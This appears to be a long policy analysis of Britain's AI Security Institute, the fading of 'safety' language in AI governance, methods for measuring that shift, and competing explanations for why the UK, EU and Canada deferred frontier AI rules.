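The institute's second new name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably followed from Trump's order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Many researchers use the new term for systems far beyond human ability, so CAISSI's name suggests a more dangerous technology than the institute's original name did.

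CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Yet by October 2026 it had a role in the Trump administration's system for testing frontier models before deployment, and the White House planned to bring in three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AISI's larger budget paid for expertise, but its access to American models was less certain because the leading developers answered to another government.

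The national institutes also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes methods that members could share without agreeing on their purpose. Canada and South Korea still had institutes with "safety" in their names, and Australia had just announced one.

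The network's members could share methods with each other, but they could not share an American company's model. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, delegates asked the United States to inform them earlier if it was going to restrict models again. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) quotes the head of South Korea's institute, who feared that American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a disadvantage.

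### Was AISI a substitute for a law?

When asked about binding rules, ministers could point to AISI, as Narayan did in the December 2025 debate on AI safety and the Cabinet Office did in September 2026. Some of the government's critics also saw the institute this way. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that binding regulation had stalled, but praised AISI for providing a safety check "without stunting innovation". A law seems less urgent if an institute can provide that check.

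Voluntary testing may also discourage legislation, because it creates relationships with developers that ministers could lose by legislating. Clifford may have had this in mind when he advised ministers to preserve developers' trust in AISI.

However, having AISI is unlikely to be why Labour dropped its law, since in January 2025 ministers planned to have both. AISI did make the delay easier to defend.

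Supporters of the institute argue that the government needs the capacity to test AI models before it imposes legal duties on developers. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started modestly with four inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Likewise, a legal duty to submit frontier models for testing would be nearly useless if the government employed nobody who could test them. Australia's plan to have its institute carry out assessments for a new regulator shows how building this capacity can lead to regulation.

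But Britain had built up an inspectorate's expertise at AISI without giving it an inspectorate's powers. The 1833 act gave the factory inspectors a right to enter factories, so a mill owner could not refuse a visit.

The claim that the new name helped AISI continue its safety work is plausible but harder to prove. Research on loss of control grew after the renaming, and American companies kept giving AISI access for more than a year while their government attacked the idea of AI safety. No one can know whether the companies would have refused if AISI had kept its old name. The new name did not prevent the refusals of September 2026.

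One drawback of calling the work "security" may be that it makes restrictions and secrecy easier to justify. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* applies the concept of securitisation, which means treating an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures and decisions by a small group, with less public debate. The United States used security as a reason to keep its models from foreigners. In Britain, the same thinking makes it easier to accept that AISI should keep its findings private.

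The evidence better supports the view that AISI gained capacity than the view that ministers kept it in name only. It had more people, a secure budget, a larger programme on the gravest risks and a place closer to the prime minister. The demotion was in its legal position, which Labour had promised to change but did not. That weakness mattered little while developers cooperated, but once they began to withhold models, AISI's scientists could do nothing about it and ministers could only try to persuade them.

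## How can the demotion of safety language be measured?

In February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its research changed much less. Anyone who counted words in British documents before and after that date would find a drop in "safety", partly because the institute's full name now counted towards "security" instead.

Measurement is still worthwhile because, without it, the claim that safety language faded depends on which quotations someone chose. Researchers have five main methods, listed here from easiest to hardest.

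| Method | Takes in | Yields | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rates | Texts and a list of words | Uses per 1,000 words | Ignores meaning |
| Log-odds comparison | Two bodies of text | The words that best distinguish them | Picks up a change of subject as readily as a change of priority |
| Topic models | Many documents or passages | Groups of related words, and each group's share of the text | Unstable on small collections |
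| Embedding similarity | Passages and a written description of a theme | A score for closeness in meaning | Cannot tell a duty from an exemption |
| Coding | Passages and written instructions | A label for each passage, with a measure of agreement | Slow when people do it; results vary between language models |

### Word rates: an example with invented figures

Suppose a government publishes two AI strategies a few years apart. Text A has 20,000 words and uses "safety" 60 times, 10 of them in the names of institutions. Text B has 18,000 words and uses it 27 times, 18 of them in names. Outside names, text A also uses "security" 20 times and text B 45 times. All these figures are invented.

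| What the researcher counts | Text A, per 1,000 words | Text B, per 1,000 words | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every "safety" | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| "Safety" outside names | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| "Safety" and every "security", outside names | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| "Safety" and relevant uses of "security", outside names | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A government can keep mentioning its safety institute long after it has stopped writing about safety, so it helps to count safety language with and without names. From text A to text B, the rate falls twofold with names included and fivefold without them. Names make up a sixth of the uses in text A but two-thirds in text B, so the raw rate hides how little text B discusses safety itself.

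The third row includes "security" because officials may now use that word for the same dangers. With it included, the fall almost disappears. But "security" can also refer to energy supplies or steady jobs, so someone has to read each use. If 10 of the 20 uses in text A and 18 of the 45 in text B are about dangers from AI, as assumed in the last row, the fall is again twofold.

Depending on the counting rule, the measured fall between the same two texts ranges from a seventh to four-fifths. Researchers should choose a rule before they count, and publish the results from the other rules alongside the one they prefer. For a question about frontier AI, the rule in the last row is the most useful because it tracks the subject even when the vocabulary changes.

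Rates are also unreliable for short texts. The statement from the Paris summit was 799 words long, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), so each use of "safety" adds 1.25 per 1,000 words, and one more use could double the rate. For a text of that length, listing every use and saying what it refers to is better.

### Log-odds: which words set two texts apart?

Text B contains only nine uses of "safety" outside names, so chance might explain some of the gap. The political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn addressed this problem in *Fightin' Words* (2008), where they looked for the words that best distinguished Democrats' speeches from Republicans' in the US Senate.

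Their method compares the odds of a word, meaning its uses divided by all the other words in the text. It first adds the same imaginary extra text to both sides, based on how people ordinarily use the word:

δ = ln[(y_A + a) / (n_A + a₀ − y_A − a)] − ln[(y_B + a) / (n_B + a₀ − y_B − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(y_A + a) + 1/(y_B + a)]

Here *y* is the number of times the word appears in each text, *n* is the length of that text, and *a* and *a₀* are the word's uses in the extra text and the extra text's length. Adding the extra text matters most for rare words. Without it, a word that appears once in text A and never in text B would have an infinite ratio and go to the top of the list.

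For the invented texts, suppose the extra text has 5,000 words and uses "safety" five times. The ratio of the odds then shrinks from 5.0 to 3.6, and *z* is 4.3. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance, so the fall looks real. But the formula treats each use as independent, and writers repeat themselves. If 40 of text A's 50 uses came from one chapter, the evidence would be weaker than *z* suggests.

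A researcher can run the calculation for every word in both texts, which is its main advantage. The words at text B's end of the ranking, perhaps "investment" or "compute", then show what replaced safety. But comparing a safety declaration with an industrial plan will always put "safety" near the top, whether or not the government changed its mind.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which attempts to score AI policies at scale, uses a related method. It gives each word a weight that rises with the word's frequency in a document and falls with the number of documents that use it. For each of five policy areas, it then subtracts the word's average weight outside the area from its average weight inside. The words that distinguished safety documents included "risk", "security" and "incident", while "workforce", "project" and "science" distinguished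 industrial policy documents. The result for "security" is a good reason to include the word in a count of safety language.

### Topic models: what else did governments write about?

A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same passages, without using a preset word list, then estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. A recent version, BERTopic, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups passages with similar numbers. People then have to read the groups and name them.

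*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) tracks EU policy over time and finds that ethics, data governance and risk dominated before the AI Act, and legal enforcement dominated afterwards. Attention to the environment and the future of work faded. The vocabulary did change, but the earlier documents were mostly voluntary ethics guidelines, and enforcement would naturally feature more in a law and its official guidance. The change is not evidence that the EU had made safety a lower priority, since an aspiration had become a legal duty.

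Researchers have since applied the same method to other international bodies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 13 documents published between 2018 and August 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, the United Nations, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The team ran the model on all 13, and a legal researcher also coded six by hand. Together, the two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes. Eight of the 13 documents came from the EU, so an average over the collection mostly describes the EU. The study compares institutions rather than the parties within them, so it can't be used to measure differences between parties.

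Thirteen documents are very few for a topic model, although splitting them into sentences helps. The results also depend on the analyst's choices. Carvão and colleagues set the number of topics at ten in each policy area so that they could compare the areas, rather than deriving the number from the texts.

### Embedding similarity: the 2026 instrument

Carvão and colleagues then used embeddings in a five-step process to score how strongly a policy relates to five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy.

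  1. They chose 91 model policies, nearly all American, partly on the advice of 24 experts.

  2. They wrote 31 short descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as incident reporting or export controls.

  3. They cut the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages of 200 words and made an embedding of each passage and each description.

  4. They compared passages with descriptions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two strings of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

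  5. For each policy and description, they kept only the best-matching passage.

The EU's AI Act scored 61.4 for safety and security and 52.9 for national security, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest in the area where the experts and researchers had placed them. The team also applied the instrument to 883 other American government documents and found broadly similar patterns.

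The instrument worked least well on safety. The 20 model policies on safety and security averaged 53.3 for that aim and 54.7 for national security. In the larger collection, the instrument and two language models disagreed mainly over which of these two labels a document should get. Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since cybersecurity belongs to both. They may be right, but the overlap makes the instrument a poor way to tell whether a government that moved from one word to the other also changed its policy.

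The instrument's safety rubric also has no line for a model that escapes its developer's control, though it covers testing, incidents, cybersecurity, human oversight, whistleblowers, audits and physical harm. And because only the best passage counts, a government could cut a chapter on testing to one good paragraph and keep the same score. The instrument is therefore unsuitable for measuring demotion, although it is suitable for finding which subjects a bill touches.

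### Coding by people and language models

The most informative method is to have someone read each passage and label it according to written instructions. The labels can distinguish a promise from a passing mention, which none of the other methods can do reliably. Two readers may disagree, so researchers have two people label the same passages and report how closely their labels match.

Simple percentages flatter the coders when the label is rare. Suppose two people read 100 passages, each labels ten as safety commitments, and they agree on only five of those. They still agree on 90 passages, because both left 85 unlabelled. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

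κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would give 82% agreement in this invented case, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers AI and work. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A deliberately broad search for AI terms found 19,411 candidates, and a language model that was not given the speaker's party picked out 5,317 about AI and work. The model's relevance labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.947 on 538 speeches, and 0.679 on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

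Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% supported adoption and investment, and 21.8% favoured regulation or restriction. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of the speeches that took a view. The radical left presented it as a threat in about nine in ten such speeches. Social democrats mentioned opportunity and threat about equally but still leaned towards adoption. On jobs, the main parties of left and right mostly favoured adoption, and the clearest dissent came from the radical left, as it did when the European Parliament voted on the Digital Omnibus.

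These figures describe parties' positions over the whole period, so they cannot show that the parties moved closer together. They also cannot be used to measure views on safety, because the largest subject within "regulation and restriction", at 36.1%, was protection for copyright, the creative industries and the media.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely than parties in opposition to call AI an opportunity, even after allowing for party family, country and year. They do not claim that taking office causes the difference. But Britain's Labour Party moved from opposition to government in 2024, so some of its new enthusiasm may be what any party would have expressed on taking office.

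No known study compares parties' language on AI safety across countries. One could follow the design of *Framing Migration* (2025), and most of the British material is already public. *Framing Migration* used parliamentary debates from 1800 to July 2025, downloaded through Hansard's public data service. The service did not supply speakers' parties, so the study used a language model to help recover them from Wikipedia. Its keyword search also picked up speeches about Palestinians moving to Egypt and Jordan, which had nothing to do with migration to Britain. A search for "safety" would similarly pick up speeches about road safety and online safety.

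Language models make large studies practical, but the choice of model can affect the results. Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same instructions for scoring the AI provisions of an American defence act. Gemini 3 Pro gave the provisions 71.3 for national security, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 38.75. A study that relies on one model should therefore publish its instructions and check a sample of the model's results against human readers' judgments, as Chueri and Törnberg did.

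### African strategies coded by hand

Some collections are small enough for people to read in full. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They considered using topic models but judged the statements too few and too varied in length, language and type.

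All 14 strategies received a "high" rating for their emphasis on development. For safety, two were rated high, five medium-high, one medium and six low. Most of the safety content was about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The governments wrote little about the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

This is fairly good evidence that African governments put development first, since the pattern holds in countries with very different economies. But it can't show whether safety language was demoted, because Iluobe and Selvan rated each country once and did not compare earlier documents with later ones. Their account of the method also gives no measure of agreement between coders, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have rated a "medium" as "low".

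### Genre, selection and meaning

The African ratings also depend heavily on the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. A researcher who compared an Ethiopian strategy from one year with a speech from the next would find a steep fall in the safety rating even if the government's position had not changed.

In Britain, comparing the Bletchley Declaration with the AI Opportunities Action Plan has this fault. The government itself pointed out that the plan focused less on safety, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). It would be fairer to compare the government's January 2025 response to the plan with its review a year later, since the same department wrote both about the same programme. Comparing everything the department published on AI in each year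 would be fairer still, because it would include safety documents that appeared separately.

Selection can mislead even when the types match. Iluobe and Selvan included only statements in which AI was the main subject, and left out some because they had no translation. That is sensible for a first study, but it misses anything a minister said about AI dangers in a speech on defence. In Britain, a collection of growth speeches would miss most of what AISI published.

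The meaning of a word can also change within one organisation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's use of "policy" surged in 2017 and 2018, with 143 uses in its web articles and more than 200 in its publications. Most had nothing to do with government, because in machine learning a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. "Safety" also covers different problems, from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a model that deceives its operators. If a government wrote more about the first and less about the second, it could use "safety" at the same rate while its interest in frontier dangers fell.

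A count of the word "safety" might not show that a government has stopped mentioning a specific commitment, because some uses of the word commit nobody to anything. Keir Starmer's foreword to DSIT's January 2025 response praised Britain's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety", and in the review DSIT published a year later he wrote of "upholding the highest standards of safety". Each adds one to the count, but between the two documents DSIT stopped mentioning the frontier law it had promised.

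Researchers often accept this problem in their published methods. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of Gulf strategies, counts a term whether it appears in a title, a description or a statement of what should happen. Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure a passage's subject, not its legal force. A clause that freed developers from safety tests could therefore score about as high as one that required them.

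A partial remedy is to record growth and safety passages separately. Pérez-Urbina did something similar in his study of AI executives. He coded sentences for and against faith in technology, then calculated both the difference between the two totals and the smaller total as a percentage of the larger. A strategy with ten growth commitments and eight safety commitments has the same difference as one with two growth commitments and no safety commitments, but the percentage is 80% for the first and zero for the second. Using both measures would distinguish a government that added growth commitments from one that dropped its safety commitments.

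### A scorecard for words, money, powers and decisions

Even perfect coding would measure only words, so a full test of demotion must also cover money, powers and decisions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful model for such a test. It scores a country's whole set of official documents on 25 criteria, from 1 for an absent provision to 5 for a fully specified one.

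Several of the framework's rules would prevent the errors described above. Before scoring, the evaluator lists the documents and fixes a cut-off date. The evaluator then cites the provision behind each score and records legal force separately from detail, because voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law. If the evaluator cannot determine from the search whether a provision exists, the item is marked "not scorable" rather than absent. The framework has not yet been tested with multiple evaluators. It also describes a country at one date, so someone would have to score the same government at two dates to find a demotion.

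The scorecard below adapts these rules to that purpose.

| Strand | What to record at both dates | Safety has fallen if | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Safety commitments in documents of the same type, with "security" coded by meaning | Commitments disappear, or lose their deadline or responsible body | More pages about growth |
| Money | Yearly spending on safety work, after inflation | Spending falls | A smaller share of a growing AI budget |
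| Powers | Duties on developers, and what public bodies can compel | Parliament or ministers repeal, delay or narrow them | A new name or a new parent department |
| Decisions | Cases in which ministers could not have both safety and growth | Safety usually gave way | Decisions in which the two did not conflict |

Two people should independently score each country, marking each strand up, down, unchanged or not scorable, and publish their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. They should not add the marks together, because a larger research budget could then cancel out the loss of a legal power, and an event that affects two strands could be counted twice.

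Applying these four measures to Britain between July 2024 and July 2026 gives a mixed result. The score for words fell because the department dropped the promises of a frontier law and a statutory AISI from its account of its plans. Money cannot be scored because the published budget totals cover different periods, although AISI's staff grew. The score for powers did not change, since AISI had none at either date. The score for decisions fell if deferring the law counts as choosing growth over safety, which depends on why ministers deferred it.

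## Why did parties that disagree on much else move the same way?

Ministers have not published the papers that would show why they deferred the frontier law, so outsiders have to infer the reason from the timing, other decisions and events abroad. The usual explanations imply different things about all three.

| Explanation | When parties would move | Which rules they would drop | Which countries would move |
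|---|---|---|---|
| Weak growth and tight budgets | When forecasts worsen | Rules thought to deter investment | Those with the weakest growth |
| Fear of falling behind the United States and China | After visible advances by either | Rules on domestic developers and users | Those with an AI industry that trails the leaders |
| American pressure | After Donald Trump's return in January 2025 | Rules that fall on American companies | Those most exposed to American tariffs |
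| Lobbying by AI firms | After companies gain access to ministers | Rules that cost the best-connected firms most | Those where the firms have most access |
| Shared advisers and think tanks | When the advisers publish or take office | Rules the advisers opposed | Those with the same advisers |
| Low salience | At any time until voters take notice | Rules without organised supporters | All those where voters rank AI low |
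| Sincere judgement | After new evidence or trouble with drafting | Rules that seem premature or unnecessary | Those whose officials saw the same problems |

### Weak growth and fear of falling behind

Labour came to power short of money. In August 2024 it withdrew Conservative computing promises worth up to £1.3 billion, which unsettled the industry, according to UKTN's *IBM, Scale AI, Deep Science Ventures* (2024). Postponing a rule costs the Treasury nothing, so it appeals to a chancellor who wants growth and cannot pay for it. The timing fits this explanation quite well, since Britain's official forecaster cut its 2025 growth forecast from 2% to 1% in March of that year, while the frontier bill was being delayed.

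But the economy grew even more slowly in 2023, when Rishi Sunak founded AISI. Critch and Luke describe the emphasis shifting back and forth between growth and risk. Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy treated AI as a source of growth, Boris Johnson and Sunak gave more weight to its dangers, and Keir Starmer returned to something like May's approach. Britain had slow growth under all four, so slow growth alone cannot explain why policy changed in 2025.

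Ministers' own words give more support to fear of falling behind as an explanation. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, Kendall (2026) called AI the engine of both economic and military power. She said five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% a year earlier. Her remedies were the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million, a plan for AI hardware, and joint standards with other middle powers.

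Fifteen days later, the King's Speech left out the frontier law. That omission did not follow from Kendall's argument, since she also said that safety work was not meant to stifle innovation. Her fear explains what Labour added to its AI policy better than it explains what Labour dropped. In the EU, the Draghi report had made an argument similar to Kendall's in September 2024, before Trump's re-election.

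### The Tech Prosperity Deal and American pressure

The American and British governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. On AI, the two governments say they intend to:

  - advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks";
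  - promote exports of chips, data centres and models;
  - run joint research programmes and share computing capacity;
  - have AISI and its American counterpart exchange staff, develop ways of measuring models and study the most advanced ones.

The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the US-UK tech deal mattered. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) points out that it did not require either government to change its laws or policies in specific ways. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* reports that the firm's specialists think the deal could still shape how British law evolves. Both may be right. Even without specific obligations, a government that has just promised "pro-innovation" frameworks has a reason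 not to surprise its partner by imposing new duties on that country's companies. But the frontier law was first delayed about six months before the deal, so the deal cannot have caused that delay.

The deal also gave ministers more to lose. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted "substantial progress" on trade first, and that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials. By October 2026 the two sides had partly revived the talks, but companies had abandoned some of their pledges.

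Kirkwood adds two other American grievances, Britain's online safety law and its digital services tax. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It is a useful comparison with the frontier law because American pressure on it is documented. A White House memorandum of February 2025 threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes discriminated against American firms. In August 2026 the administration said its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it would reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

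Such threats can work. Canada gave up its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But Britain still had its tax in October 2026. It had dropped its frontier law by then, although no known American demand mentions that law.

Fear of Washington may have driven British policy even though ministers kept the tax, which they might have been expected to drop first. The tax raises money and is already in force, whereas they could give up an undrafted law simply by doing nothing. They may have done so to avoid a quarrel that nobody had yet started, but this is an inference from press reports in early 2025 that the government wanted to align with Washington.

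### What the records of meetings show

Between July and December 2024, technology companies and their lobby groups had 161 recorded meetings with ministers and senior officials, about six a week. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* breaks the total down:

  - 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft;
  - 47 between the same companies and senior officials;
  - 24 between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition.

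Kyle met people from or close to the industry 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor (Stacey and Milmo, 2025, *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*). He had another 15 meetings with seven American companies between January and March 2025 (Tech.eu, 2025, *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon*). The later meetings matter more for the frontier law because its date slipped in the same months.

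The official register of ministers' meetings, DSIT (2025), lists only the minister, the date, the organisation and a line about the purpose of each meeting. It also leaves some people out. Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that the Guardian made four freedom of information requests over 12 months to learn about the meetings of one adviser, Varun Chandra.

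One document comes closer to showing influence over the law itself. On 24 July 2024 Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for 25 minutes. According to papers obtained by Democracy for Sale, Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on AI "opportunities, legislation and safety". The promised law would have bound his company. The published account does not include his advice.

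The dates are also evidence against a simple lobbying explanation. The King's Speech left out the bill a week before Kyle met Hassabis. In January 2025, after all 161 meetings, ministers promised the bill again. If companies persuaded the government to drop it, they probably did so after that.

In September 2024 Kyle told Amazon that he "would advocate" for it with the competition regulator, which was then investigating the company. This is good evidence of his sympathies, though on a different subject. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* quotes him defending his meetings: "That's how you deliver value for the public". His department pointed to £44 billion of AI investment in the previous year. A minister who wanted that investment for his own reasons would have held many of the same meetings, so the number of meetings supports the growth explanation about as well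 as the lobbying one.

### Blair, Hague and advice across parties

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, began publishing joint reports called *A New National Purpose* in February 2023. Their report on AI followed in June, when Sunak was prime minister. It called for much more public computing capacity and for the government's new AI taskforce to report directly to the prime minister. It also proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and might later support an international regulator.

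The government founded AISI five months later, and Labour's Action Plan eventually promised much more computing capacity. The resemblance shows that the same programme was respectable in both parties before Labour took office. It does not prove that Blair and Hague caused either decision, since other people were making similar proposals.

However, that programme combined growth with safety. Matt Clifford, who advised both Sunak and Starmer, also wanted ministers to keep AISI and clarify the rules for frontier models. Shared advisers therefore help explain why Labour kept so much Conservative policy, but not why it dropped the law.

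The Tony Blair Institute continued to link the two aims. The subtitle of its *What the UK Thinks About AI* is about building public trust to accelerate adoption, and ministers already used a similar argument. Hansen blames other advisers, including the former Labour minister Peter Mandelson, Starmer's chief of staff Morgan McSweeney and the think tank Labour Together, but he cites no document that connects them to the decision on the bill.

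### Did ministers sincerely think the law was premature?

In January 2025 Starmer said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it" (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). This is a reasonable argument for waiting, because a law that sets the wrong threshold for dangerous models could burden harmless ones and miss new kinds of risk, and Parliament might take years to correct it.

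But a government waiting to learn would probably have consulted, and Labour never issued its promised consultation. Ministers also do not seem to have decided that the risks were overstated. AISI's research on loss of control grew after 2025, and Kendall said in her RUSI speech that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Someone who believes that can still think it is too early for a law, but should be in more of a hurry to find out what the law should contain.

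### What British voters told pollsters

Voters had not asked ministers for lighter rules. In November 2024 NatCen, a research institute, surveyed a random sample of UK adults for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). Seven in ten said laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI, according to results published the next March (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute ran a second poll, solely on regulation, in late 2025, and Opinium asked about the subject again in September 2026 for LBC (*Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*).

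| Poll | Sample | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatCen, November 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" | 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% in the previous survey |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025 | 1,928 UK adults | AI products should be held back until they are "proved to be safe", despite the delay | 89% agreed |
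| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025 | Same | Britain should "keep up with other countries on AI", at the price of less strict regulation | 38% agreed |
| Opinium, September 2026 | UK adults | Should there be more regulation of AI, or less? | 69% more, 6% less |

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from its second poll that the shift away from regulation was out of step with public attitudes (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). The poll appeared a day after Kendall had in effect ruled out an overarching AI bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). In Computer Weekly, Lord Holmes used the finding to argue for his own bill.

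The finding is sound for AI in general but less clear for frontier models. None of the four questions mentions these models or a law for the few companies that develop them. In the NatCen survey, people could choose as many options as they liked, and saying that laws would make them more comfortable is weaker than demanding laws. Hardly anyone will disagree that products should be safe, though the question about this does at least mention a delay. The most informative figure is the 38% who would accept lighter rules to keep up with other countries, because the government's own reasoning was similar.

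### Why no party gained by offering rules

Few voters choose a party because of its AI policy. Between 1 and 8 July 2026, Ipsos asked 1,003 British adults, "What do you see as the most/other important issues facing Britain today?" The eleven most common answers in Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) include immigration, the economy, housing and education, but not AI. The eleventh came from 11% of respondents.

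A popular policy can lose a party votes, as a hypothetical example shows. If 720 of 1,000 voters want AI laws, but only 2% of those would change their vote to get them, a party that promises the laws can gain about 14 votes. If 300 voters care most about the economy, and a rival persuades 5% of them to switch by arguing that the laws would drive investment away, the party loses 15 votes, about one more than it gained, even though 72% of voters support the policy.

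Parties also had no division among voters to exploit. *BSA 42: Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) found that laws and regulations would make 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents to the NatCen survey more comfortable with AI, and 70% of the most right-wing third. Income and digital skills predicted attitudes to regulation better than politics did. A YouGov poll found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, with little difference between supporters of different parties, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

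Voters may also doubt a promise of rules. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds that people support governing AI but have low or middling trust in companies, and often in governments too. In the Ada Lovelace poll, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when it regulated AI. Labour had already won an election with this promise and then let it lapse, so voters had some reason to doubt the next one.

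Public inattention to an issue strengthens other influences on policy, but does not itself push policy in any particular direction. Sunak could make AI safety a personal cause when few voters were asking for it, and Starmer could let the law slip for the same reason. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on subjects the public ignores, because politicians then depend on business for expertise and face little scrutiny.

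### Testing the explanations on Britain, the EU and Canada

Public demand cannot explain why governments loosened or dropped rules, since the public favoured regulation. In a survey of 11 countries in spring 2024, most people in every country wanted an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. By September 2026, Canadians held similar views to Europeans. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on a Public First poll for Politico, puts support for a pause in developing more powerful AI at 45% to 51% in Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Spain and the United States.

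The EU is the strongest evidence against American pressure as the main cause. Its duties on frontier models fall mainly on American companies, so pressure from Washington or lobbying by those companies should have removed these duties first, but the EU kept them intact. It instead delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which affect thousands of European businesses, as the growth explanation predicts. European companies did lobby, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They got most of that delay for high-risk uses and none for frontier models.

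Canada's AI bill lapsed because the parliamentary session ended, two weeks before Trump took office, so none of the seven explanations is needed to account for it. Carney's later decision not to revive the bill does need explaining, but at the time Canada faced American tariffs, weak growth and worries about losing its AI companies, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced him.

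Concern about growth and falling behind is therefore the only explanation that fits the direction of policy in all three places, but it is too general to explain the details. The EU's economy was hardly stronger than Britain's, yet the EU kept its frontier duties while Britain never created any. The most likely reason is that they started from different positions. To remove the EU's duties, politicians would have had to propose it openly and win votes in the European Parliament and the Council. British ministers could avoid creating duties by not drafting a bill, and they risked little politically because so few voters were watching.

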